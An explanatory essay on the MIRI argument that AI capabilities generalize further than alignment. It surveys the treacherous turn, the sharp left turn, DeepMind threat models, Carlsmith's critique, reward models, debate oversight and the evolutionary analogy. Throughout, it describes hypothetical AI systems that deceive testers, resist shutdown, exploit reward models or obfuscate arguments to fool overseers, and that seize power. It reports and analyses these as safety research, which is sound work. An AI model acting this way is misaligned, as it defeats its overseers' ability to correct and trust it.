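# The MIRI argument that AI capabilities generalize further than alignment

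## The claim that the danger is competent AI with the wrong goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the AI system most likely to destroy humanity is a highly capable one that pursues a goal nobody meant to give it. Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. Soares left Google in 2014 to join MIRI and is now its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if developers built a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at every kind of mental work) with today's methods, it would acquire unintended goals and almost certainly end human life. In October 2026, a podcast host asked Soares whether he saw a better than 50% chance that humans would be gone within ten years, and he said that was how it looked to him (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer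 Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, 2026). He added that he does not think the outcome is inevitable.

*The Problem* (2024), MIRI's summary of its position, makes four claims in sequence: AI progress will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. The main support for the third claim is that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

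In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky lists reasons to expect catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, but he does not claim that the problem has no solution. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. His standard for success is also low enough that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doubts that anyone will find the right methods in time, because the first sufficiently bad failure would leave nobody to try again.

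### Mistakes and misalignment

AI systems can do harm in quite different ways, and the MIRI argument is about only one of them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort the routes to severe harm into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user asks for the harm, for instance by getting help with a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.
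- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI that runs a power grid might not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overload it and cause an outage.
- **Structural risks:** the harm comes out of the way many people, organizations and AI systems act on one another, and no single one of them is at fault.

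The definition of misalignment depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues deliberately use very broadly. It covers a model that has picked up an "instinctive" bias, and a model whose training has left it honestly convinced that its developer is wrong and some harmful act is good. Misalignment in their sense therefore requires neither malice nor concealment.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. A mistake involves no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare (partly, they concede, because they set the bar for "severe" very high). One of their remedies for AI mistakes is to make the system more capable. A grid controller that understands transmission lines better will burn out fewer of them. The same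 remedy backfires for a misaligned system, because better planning helps it achieve more of its bad goal. Yudkowsky and Soares also have more capable systems in mind. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that at least matches the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

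Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it, over a vast number of examples, until its outputs score well. Its capabilities are the things it can then do, such as predicting, planning, persuading and writing code. Its alignment is the degree to which it pursues what its developers intend. Both can generalize, meaning that they can hold up in situations unlike those in training. A change from the training situations to different ones is called a distribution shift. A system whose capabilities fail under distribution shift is clumsy and makes mistakes. The MIRI argument is about a shift after which the system is still capable but no longer aligned.

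The claim rests on two older ideas, both of which Yudkowsky takes as given in *AGI Ruin*. One is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. His stock example is a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about the book of the same name, calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of the case for doom. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily work out what is good and then want it. But it leaves open which goals a given training process will produce, so a person can accept orthogonality and still expect training to go fine.

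The other idea is instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give an agent reason to survive, gain resources and avoid being changed. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applies it to the paperclip maker, which in many situations would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. People who can switch the machine off or rewrite it would be one such threat.

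### Bostrom's treacherous turn

The same chapter contains a story that also circulates as an extract titled *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. In the story, AI systems spread through trains, cars, factories and armies, and occasionally fail. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators attribute these incidents to errors of judgment, and many people conclude that the systems need to be smarter. As the systems become smarter, accidents become less common, and everyone concludes from the data that the smarter the AI, the safer it is.

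Then a research group gets close to general machine intelligence. It tests its system in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), where the system behaves well, and its behavior improves as it gets more intelligent. Anyone who still worries is in a weak position because earlier alarmists were repeatedly wrong, large industries and many careers depend on the technology, and the test results are as good as they could be. When the researchers let the system out, it turns against them.

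Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He calls this reversal the treacherous turn. An AI cooperates while it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts to remake the world according to its own values. Those values can stay the same throughout, even though cooperation stops serving them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* describes thresholds below which an AI does best by trading with people and looking friendly, so that programmers have less reason to shut it down or modify it. Once past those thresholds, it can take what it wants and resist correction.

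Bostrom warns against assuming that a dangerous AI must care about its own survival. If it expects its makers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, it might deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers draw a false lesson and trust the successor too much.

In another variant, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and while it is weak, the only way to do that is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more reliably. It does so if nobody can stop it, and otherwise may hide the plan until nobody can.

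Bostrom counts both the early schemer and the late discoverer as treacherous turns. The alignment wiki Arbital separates them, and Arbital's *Context disaster* has some notation that makes the difference exact. Let $V$ be the value of an outcome by human lights, with zero for never running the AI at all, and let $U$ be what the AI maximizes. Early on the AI chooses $\pi_1$, the plan that scores best on $U$ among the few it can carry out. Later it chooses $\pi_2$ from a much wider range. In both cases the programmers at first expect good results, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{people}}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0$, and in both cases the later plan is bad, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V \mid \pi_2] < 0$. The cases differ in what the AI itself expects at the start:

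- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V \mid \pi_1] > 0$ for the sponsor's AI before it thinks of electrodes. Arbital's name for this is "more options, more problems".
- $\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V \mid \pi_1] < 0$ for a treacherous turn in the strict sense. The AI already foresees an outcome that people would hate, and they do not.

One objection to the strict version is that it requires a lot of the AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon gets complicated. If so, a system with bad values would probably give itself away early. According to the LessWrong entry, the answer depends partly on how many tasks reward being smarter in general and how few reward having exactly a human's goals, which is close to the question Soares took up.

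### Soares's sharp left turn

In June 2022, Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes very far outside its training. He expected it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less singlehandedly, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. He wrote that "in the same stroke" its alignment will turn out to be shallow and fail to generalize. He called this moment the sharp left turn. He means that the AI reaches intelligence "general enough to be dangerous", of the sort that humans have and chimpanzees lack. It could get there by rewriting itself into something smarter, but it doesn't have to.

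He illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulated environments. The researchers describe an objective in English, and the system learns to pursue it. They train it to accept shutdown by letting certain characters remove it from a game, and to have a low impact on its surroundings by not strip-mining in Minecraft. They also give it moral dilemmas, which it learns to answer as well as anything else. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy.

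Then the system's capabilities leap. OpenMind had also trained it out of the error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and this lesson carries over to the new situations, but the lesson about shutdown does not. The system starts to want to avoid shutdown, and to deceive its operators where that helps. Soares's explanation is that a system learns the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from very many tasks, while nothing comparable pulls its goals toward those of its makers. Instrumental convergence makes this worse, because the trained habit of accepting shutdown now has to compete with a general reason to survive.

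Soares borrows a test for real success from Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the strawberry would show that the AI is capable, and making strawberries rather than something else would show that people can direct it. Stopping afterward would suggest corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let its operators correct it or shut it down.

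Soares himself raises the objection that his theory is impossible to refute if good behavior before the left turn doesn't count as evidence against it. He replies that he is naming in advance the evidence that would not change his mind, such as a language model's good answers to moral questions. He says a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and perhaps so could seeing AI pass important capability thresholds without a left turn. He also admits that, on his view, most skeptics will stay skeptical until it is too late, and he calls this property of his model inconvenient. His position leaves little evidence that anyone could use to test the theory on existing systems.

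The two turns are easy to confuse because each begins with good test results and ends in disaster. In Bostrom's main version, the AI under test already has the goals that will do the damage and is hiding them. OpenMind's system is hiding nothing, and its good behavior is real but does not extend to what the system later becomes. In principle, a researcher who could read an AI's thoughts would find the hidden goals of Bostrom's AI in the sandbox, but might find none in OpenMind's system before the leap. Arbital's notation does not quite fit Soares's case either, because it holds $U$ fixed, while in his case the trained restraints themselves give way.

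A sharp left turn can also lead to a treacherous turn. In the toy model on LessWrong, the left turn happens when a narrow AI suddenly becomes general and breaks the assumptions behind its safeguards. The treacherous turn comes later, when the AI becomes smart enough to take over the world. OpenMind's system follows the same order, learning to deceive only after its alignment has failed.

### How much of the claim the danger needs

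In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, of DeepMind's alignment team, split the sharp left turn into separate claims. Their analysis is part of a series that Krakovna, who posts as Vika, gathered in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). The claims are these:

- **Claim 1:** capabilities generalize far. The AI does well in many new domains that its training did not target, with no tuning for them.
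- **Claim 1a (optional):** capabilities in different domains all generalize at the same time.
- **Claim 1b (optional):** they do so in a discrete jump, and not continuously.
- **Claim 2:** alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition, and people need techniques of a different kind.
- **Claim 3:** people cannot step in to prevent or align the transition, either because they do not notice it or because they notice and cannot solve the problem in time.

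Claim 1 matters because nobody is going to train an AI directly to disempower humanity. If a system is good at that, the skill must have come from training on something else. The team suggested that this could happen once an AI does much of its learning outside the training process, for example by accumulating notes to itself. Alignment methods that adjust the model during training would then not affect what it learned afterwards.

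Krakovna later judged that the danger does not depend on every claim in the list. She treats the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model that her team agrees on, which requires far generalization (claim 1) and a failure to intervene (claim 3). The broader model does not require capabilities to arrive together or in a jump. It does require some alignment technique to fail, but the failure can be an ordinary one, such as tools for inspecting a model's reasoning missing a deception. Finding Soares's leap implausible therefore does not rule out the danger from competent AI with the wrong goals. Shah and colleagues, including Krakovna, assume that general capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps, but they still treat misalignment as one of the two risks to concentrate on.

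Eight members of the team also rated their agreement with each item on Yudkowsky's list, and Krakovna published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). They agreed most with the items about the basic danger. They thought that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training a system on even an exact and simple objective does not give it that objective as its own goal. They disagreed most with Yudkowsky's strategic conclusions, such as the claim that somebody must use AGI for one drastic act to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. The ratings are rough, because respondents often accepted a statement while doubting that it made the risk much worse, and some worked from one-line summaries. About a year later Krakovna guessed that the overall pattern still held, perhaps with a slight drift toward disagreement, though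 she had not repeated the survey.

The team disagreed about whether capabilities generalize further than alignment, and about Yudkowsky's reason for thinking so, which is that general intelligence has a simple core and alignment has none. One respondent mostly agreed that capabilities go further by default, but hoped that an AGI might generalize alignment because humans can. Another thought that "help this agent" sounds like a fairly simple core for alignment. A third would not rule out a system that tends toward alignment on its own, the way Yudkowsky and Soares expect systems to tend toward competence.

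## Why skill might carry over to new situations better than good goals

Yudkowsky's argument in items 21 to 24 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* starts from the claim that "reality hits back" when a model has false beliefs. Questions about what the world is like, how to find out, and which actions have which effects have more or less one set of right answers. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error) then pushes the belief toward the truth. Gradient descent also corrects a model whose whole way of forming beliefs is faulty, because that fault leads to wrong predictions too.

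Goals get no such correction. Suppose two AI assistants behave identically on every training example, but one aims to keep its users well informed and the other aims to get them to click "approve". They score equally, so training doesn't favor the first. In a new situation where informing users and pleasing them require different answers, the second assistant will please them, and this won't be a mistake given its goal. Thinking harder won't necessarily change that goal, because a mind could reflect on any of endlessly many goals and still endorse it.

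Yudkowsky expects this of any outer optimizer, meaning a process that shapes a mind from outside, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network. He concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." This conclusion applies only to systems whose skills have started to extend far beyond their training.

### Errors that correct themselves

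The same asymmetry can appear on a small scale, without a leap in intelligence. Suppose a flaw in the training data biases a model toward answers that start with a 2 on logarithm problems. Later, the model uses a logarithm to design a suspension bridge. The wrong answer conflicts with its other calculations or makes the simulated bridge behave implausibly in a storm. A reasonably capable model will trace the problem to the logarithm and recalculate it, overriding the bias. It can do this without retraining because the mistake interferes with whatever task it is doing.

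Suppose that developers try to teach the model to be nice, but their raters give slightly higher marks to flattery. The model ends up wanting both to do things that seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire. But that desire doesn't cause a practical failure, such as a bridge collapsing, and what the model does about it depends on what else the model wants. It might decide that it dislikes flattering people, or that it dislikes being nice, or it might merge the two into a new trait that nobody planned.

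One reply is that the model could want to have whatever values its developers meant to give it, and would then treat the desire for dependence as a bug. But the developers would first have to train that want into it, cleanly enough to override its other wants, which is the original problem again. Still, a model that cares mostly about its users' welfare has its own reason to stop making them dependent, so goals that start out close enough to the right ones might improve on reflection, without outside help.

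Sloppy training also does less damage to skill than to goals. Real training setups contain wrong labels, bugs and shortcuts their designers didn't foresee. If someone mistakenly trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, it will learn less about the weather than planned but will still learn a great deal. A model can even become more capable by working out how to cheat on a test. But a reward that favors agreeable answers over sincere ones teaches the wrong goal, and a model with exactly the intended values may score worse than one that takes every chance to please the graders.

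### The attractor and the free parameter

In item 22 of the list, Yudkowsky claims that general intelligence has a simple core. The DeepMind team was divided on this claim. He argues that this core explains why general intelligence exists, rather than just a collection of unrelated tricks, and why developers can't easily confine a skill to the uses they have in mind. For example, any method of driving red cars will also drive blue ones.

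Soares describes this core as an "attractor well". An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl from any side. Here the starting points are the many tasks that teach an AI the same lessons about thinking. Soares compares the structure behind those lessons to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for anything people count. A system can become impressive after moving only a short way down the well. People are far from ideal reasoners, yet they outdo chimpanzees at an enormous range of things.

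The well has what Soares calls a free parameter, which is the thing the system optimizes for. In Arbital's notation, an agent that plans toward an outcome picks

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[U \mid \pi]$$

where $U$ is its goal. Better forecasts of what each plan will lead to, and a better search through the possible plans, are useful for almost any $U$, so almost any training improves them. But they do nothing to determine $U$ itself.

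Yudkowsky mostly asserts, rather than argues, that alignment has no simple core of its own. His main evidence is human evolution, the one known case in which an outer optimizer produced general intelligence. The DeepMind respondent disagreed and suggested "help this agent" as a simple core. If training can easily find a goal like that, the goal may not be a free parameter after all, and the rest of the argument is much weaker.

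### Why shutdown is hard to teach

A wrong goal would matter less if the system let people correct it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to, for reasons he gives in items 23 and 24. One obstacle is instrumental convergence, which he sums up by saying that an AI can't bring anyone coffee if it is dead. MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people switch it off without trying to get switched off.

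Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways to make a powerful AI safe. A "sovereign" would want exactly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, so people could safely leave it in charge with no means of stopping it. He thinks human values are too complicated for anyone to teach on the first try. A corrigible AI would have imperfect goals but accept correction. He considers this less hopeless but still unworkable, because corrigibility conflicts with the core of general intelligence.

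Yudkowsky compares training a system to accept shutdown with training one on arithmetic until it has learned the general rules, then trying to make it answer, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555. The arithmetic training may work on a particular set of problems, but it will very likely fail on unfamiliar ones, because everything else the system has learned about addition implies that the answer is 444. He expects a trained willingness to accept shutdown to break in the same way, and he calls the failure "incredibly likely" for a system whose skills generalize that far.

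Comparing a machine that lets people switch it off to a false sum assumes a lot, because the machine has made no error of logic. Allowing the shutdown conflicts with its goals only if it is pursuing some future outcome that the shutdown would prevent.

### How exact the goals have to be

Joe Carlsmith attacked the argument at roughly this point in November 2025, shortly before he started a job at the AI company Anthropic. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes the central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A month later, Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, laid that argument out in steps, which go roughly like this:

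1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange, alien drives that happen to earn high scores in training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind can get what it likes best, because it can take over the world.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, it will take over and create a worthless world.

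Carlsmith isn't sure about the first step. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from early on, and he thinks this makes their motives more likely to form around those concepts. Natural selection couldn't shape human motives around genetic fitness in this way, because early humans had no concept of it. He also thinks that many pessimists treat the evidence inconsistently. They took the weird behavior of Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a sign that alignment is hard, so they should take the scarcity of similar cases since then as a sign that it is easier. Even so, he finds it quite plausible that current AIs have alien motives, and he accepts this for the sake of argument in most of the essay.

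Carlsmith's main objection is that disaster doesn't follow. Small flaws in a sovereign's values could be ruinous, and he accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term values would leave a nearly worthless world. But he wants people to build AIs that follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power, not sovereigns, and the motives this requires are mostly about actions. Someone with a firm rule against lying refuses to lie now, even if that means telling five lies later. An AI could likewise check whether an action follows its instructions, and take it even though obeying will get it shut down. The coffee argument applies much less to such an AI, because it isn't trying to maximize its obedience over time.

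Motives of this kind can also work when they are somewhat wrong. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI will eventually do something odd, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where the oddity leads to a grab for power. Image classifiers are similar. They can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would never fool a person, so they evidently don't see cats as people do, yet they are reliable enough on most new photographs. Recognizing a cat also leaves more room for error than producing the most catlike image possible, and Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognizing the cat.

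He therefore asks for an argument that *corrigibility* is fragile, which he hasn't seen anyone make. Yudkowsky and others have argued that *value* is fragile, so that optimizing hard for a slightly wrong goal ruins the result. To make the case for corrigibility, they would need to show more than that an AI's motives won't generalize perfectly. They would need to show that a slightly different set of rules for choosing actions, one that produces identical behavior in training and testing, would probably lead to catastrophic power-seeking in the real situations that matter.

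This is a gap in the book's case, but Carlsmith lists several gaps in his own alternative too. People will want AIs that carry out long projects, such as making money over ten years. An AI that isn't allowed to break the law will make less money, so the goal gives it a reason to get around the rule. A clever planner might find a route to power that the rule doesn't quite cover, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. The rule might also carry too little weight when the AI could gain a lot, or so much weight that the AI avoids doing anything useful.

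How bad this is depends on how easily the AI could take over. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that the AI might still not try to take over, because it might be averse to the methods or to the risk of failing. This is a good reply for AIs of intermediate ability, whose opportunities people can still restrict. He cares most about these AIs because he hopes they will help solve alignment for their successors. The reply is much weaker for a superintelligence that could take over with almost no effort or risk.

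Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, because it would be smarter and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid much of this shift. They could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level. At some point, though, it would have its first real opportunity to go rogue. The comparison with cat pictures is least helpful there, because a scheming AI might behave well in order to mislead its testers, which image classifiers don't do. Carlsmith treats such scheming as a separate problem and says he is very worried about it. He is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that people could rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives, but he calls doing so extremely dangerous.

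### Is judging easier than doing?

Some critics even expect alignment to generalize *further* than capabilities, because they think judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Their first piece of evidence comes from chatbot training, where developers commonly use a reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs by how good people would judge them. The reward model is often a small addition to a much larger system, sometimes a single layer, and developers have rarely put serious effort into training it. It works well anyway, which would be surprising if judging were the hard part.

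Judging a result is often easier than producing it in other areas too. Checking a proof generally takes far less work than finding one. Young children know what they want and can tell when things have gone wrong long before they can do much about either. Adults often don't know what they want or can't get it, but they rarely mistake a terrible situation for a good one.

A judge that is unsure about an outcome can also assume it is bad and usually lose little, whereas an agent acting in an uncertain world has to explore by just the right amount. People often write about their values, so a model that learns to predict human writing picks up those values with almost no extra training. Language models could judge ethical cases about as well as people when AI agents were still struggling with long tasks in the real world, although agents have improved a great deal since then.

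The weak point is that a system can know what people value without being moved by it, so Soares said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions would not change his mind. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, he argued, but nobody should expect a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence to be more willing than a similarly enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat purely for the sake of its genes.

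That answer works less well against the argument from reward models. Developers use a reward model's scores to train the AI, so the knowledge in the reward model affects what the AI does. If the scores stay accurate in new situations, continued training on them could make the AI behave well there too.

But the scores have to stay accurate while a powerful system is looking for ways to raise them. Defenders of the optimistic view concede that the system in training might find weaknesses in the reward model, particularly if nothing restrains the search and the system is much more powerful than the reward model. They also concede that this gap in power is typical of current practice. This undercuts their first piece of evidence, because the small size of reward models, which suggests that judging is easy, also makes them easier to exploit. The comparison with proofs fails too, because a reward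 model isn't guaranteed to reject every bad answer the way a sound proof checker rejects every false proof, however clever its author. Nor does caution help when the reward model has been fooled, because it then gives a wrong score without registering any uncertainty.

Yudkowsky also raises an objection that applies even to a perfect reward model. Human raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a model that predicts their ratings perfectly will give high scores to outputs that exploit those mistakes. In MIRI's list, he therefore treats human feedback as an inaccurate description of what people want, and one that becomes lethal if a strong enough system maximizes it.

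### Judging the work of stronger systems

The raters' task gets harder as AI systems overtake them. Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully work out the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. He gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who could study the design of an air conditioner without making a mistake and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. He concludes that no plan will be both simple enough for people to check and powerful enough to save the world.

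Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AIs whose work people can't easily judge. One of its best-known methods is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue over the answer to a question, and a human decides who won. The hope is that a strong AI can find the flaw in its opponent's case and explain it, so that the judge only has to follow the explanation.

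Irving and Yudkowsky argued about scalable oversight in person for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving had worked at several AI labs and at AISI, the British government's AI security institute, and is now chief scientist of a new organization called Resolution. They began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and each held up a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signaled strong disagreement, according to *Transcript* (2026), by the LessWrong user gustaf.

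He disagrees with Yudkowsky but is still concerned about the pace of AI. When an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, asked him when the right time to slow down would be, he answered "Now." He thought it would be hard for one actor to slow down alone, but an agreement among fewer than ten people could probably bring about a slowdown.

Debate has a known weakness called obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest AI breaks a false claim into so many steps that even its honest opponent can't find the faulty one. The judge sees two confident debaters and no error. Irving has written that most follow-up experiments on scalable oversight, whether or not they used debate, were too underpowered to detect this problem. He hopes for more trials with human participants and for datasets designed to expose it. Good results from the earlier experiments are therefore weak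 evidence that people could reliably judge an AI much more capable than themselves.

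## What human evolution shows, and whether the change would be sudden

Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored only inclusive genetic fitness, which means success in passing on one's genes, directly and through relatives. Humans still managed to walk on the Moon, although selection had never favored skill at building rockets. They also invented contraception, which lets them avoid passing on their genes.

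### Two lessons from one case

Item 16 of MIRI's list, the claim about training objectives that the DeepMind team largely accepted, is about goals. Yudkowsky's example is human evolution. Soares adds that apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Humans, unlike apes, can reason about fitness, but they still mostly eat and have sex for the old reasons.

In item 15, Yudkowsky argues that human behavior diverged from fitness late and quickly. By his estimate, farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff of modern humans, and even farming didn't immediately cause the divergence. That happened during a later, fast burst of technology, when many of the conditions that had kept behavior in line with fitness failed at about the same time. Someone watching the first 40,000 years would have seen little to worry about. Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems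 to appear together in the same way after a sharp gain in an AI's capabilities.

A person can accept that AIs would pick up wrong goals but reject the claim that the change would be sudden. On that view, developers would have time to notice the problem and try again.

Yudkowsky expects skeptics to answer that gradient descent differs from natural selection. He replies that they are giving far more weight to cases in which no general intelligence appeared than to the only case in which one did. But that is still one case, and how much we can learn about AI from it depends on why it happened.

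### Pope's arithmetic

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) offers an explanation that would make the human case irrelevant. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned during its life is lost, and all that remains is a slight change in the genes of the next generation. Humans lose less because culture lets them pass on some of what they learn.

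Pope supposes, conservatively, that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes

$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

updates, or about 1.2 billion, while natural selection takes one step. If only one ten-thousandth of that learning reaches later generations, culture still moves about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. The inputs are guesses, and the calculation treats one update in a brain as worth one step of selection (Pope thinks it is probably worth more). But they would have to be wrong by several orders of magnitude before culture stopped looking much faster.

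On this account, brains improved smoothly, and human abilities took off because culture preserved a huge amount of learning that had previously been lost with each generation. Pope sees no comparable loss in AI training. Developers spend most of their computing power on one big model, rather than training vast numbers of small models and deleting each one, keeping only a slight change to the design. They do start each new model from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest one, so recovering what they learned wouldn't produce anything like the human takeoff.

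Pope also considers designs with both an inner and an outer learning process. One well-known method spent 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process. He argues that to repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose training objective makes no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and leave it unsupervised. He thinks no sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capabilities.

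Pope also rejects the lesson about goals. People who draw it treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. But humans keep learning all their lives, and nobody alive today grew up among the first modern humans. A person born now starts learning with a brain of the same design as theirs, but in a world with ice cream and birth control. He therefore calls ancestral and modern humans two training runs on different data. Their different behavior doesn't show what happens when one trained system moves to a new environment.

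Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with a sharp upturn around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could gather their own training data, for instance by running biology experiments much faster than human scientists. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and easier to study in advance. The second worries him more, because models get their values largely from their data, and several generations of training on other models' outputs could have effects that are hard to predict. He also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic clash between any pair of them. But people made those advances at 2023 capability levels, so they aren't evidence about Yudkowsky's prediction, which concerns far more capable systems.

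### How much the explanation explains

Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI if we understand why human abilities took off and if that cause is absent from AI development. Critics doubt the first condition. Many animals already pass on learning without genes, for example when their young imitate them. In parts of the monkey brain, about a tenth of the neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If passing on more learning was such a large and easy gain, it is odd that animals had not already evolved to do much more of it.

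Perhaps our ancestors could already pass things on but had nothing worth passing on. Once ideas began to spread faster than they died out, a second evolutionary process could start among the ideas themselves, which could have led to the use of fire, symbolic language and trade. If so, a small addition set off an enormous change, which would make sudden jumps in AI more plausible. Pope's version may still be right, since imitation can show how to do something but not why it works, while speech can convey both. But nobody has established it firmly enough to dismiss the evidence from evolution altogether.

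Pope's explanation also seems to cover only part of the history. A commenter on his post, yefreitor, pointed out that farming societies later pulled far ahead of other human groups. Those groups had the same kind of brain and already had culture, so the bottleneck Pope describes can't explain the gap.

There is a logical objection as well. Suppose human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their fitness. Optimists could reasonably have cited this as good news about AI. Let $S$ be the claim that AI will go through a sharp left turn, and $E$ the fact that humans went through something like one. Then

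$$P(S) = P(E)\,P(S \mid E) + P(\neg E)\,P(S \mid \neg E).$$

The probability of $S$ before looking at history is an average of its probabilities after each possible finding. If the reassuring history would have lowered the probability, the actual history must raise it. The formula doesn't determine the size of the increase, which a good explanation specific to biology could make very small. The actual history is therefore some evidence for $S$, though it may be weak.

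An AI's inner learner also only has to become too fast or too capable for the people supervising it, not billions of times stronger than its training process. Pope's point about two training runs is less reassuring than it seems, because developers keep training new and more capable models on new data. If that kind of training is enough to change a system's goals, it could change an AI's goals too.

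### Ev, who left her creations alone

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, and offers a story in its place. In the story, a demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

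When she returns, people are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game worlds from their sofas. Some dislike the hunger drive she gave them and take Ozempic to weaken it. They have the drives she installed, but she would have struggled to predict what they now do and want. She never managed to make them want fitness itself. If they did, Byrnes notes, men would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. This failure made little difference in her test environment but mattered a great deal once people could remake their surroundings.

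In this story a human life corresponds to a training run, as Pope says it should, but the problem still appears. Later runs turn out differently because earlier humans changed the world they take place in. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift. Humans cause it by coming up with ideas, judging which ones make sense, and building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without being given any new data. An AI that could do the same in every field would keep creating options that its developers never tested. Failed predictions would still correct its beliefs about those options, but they would not correct its goals.

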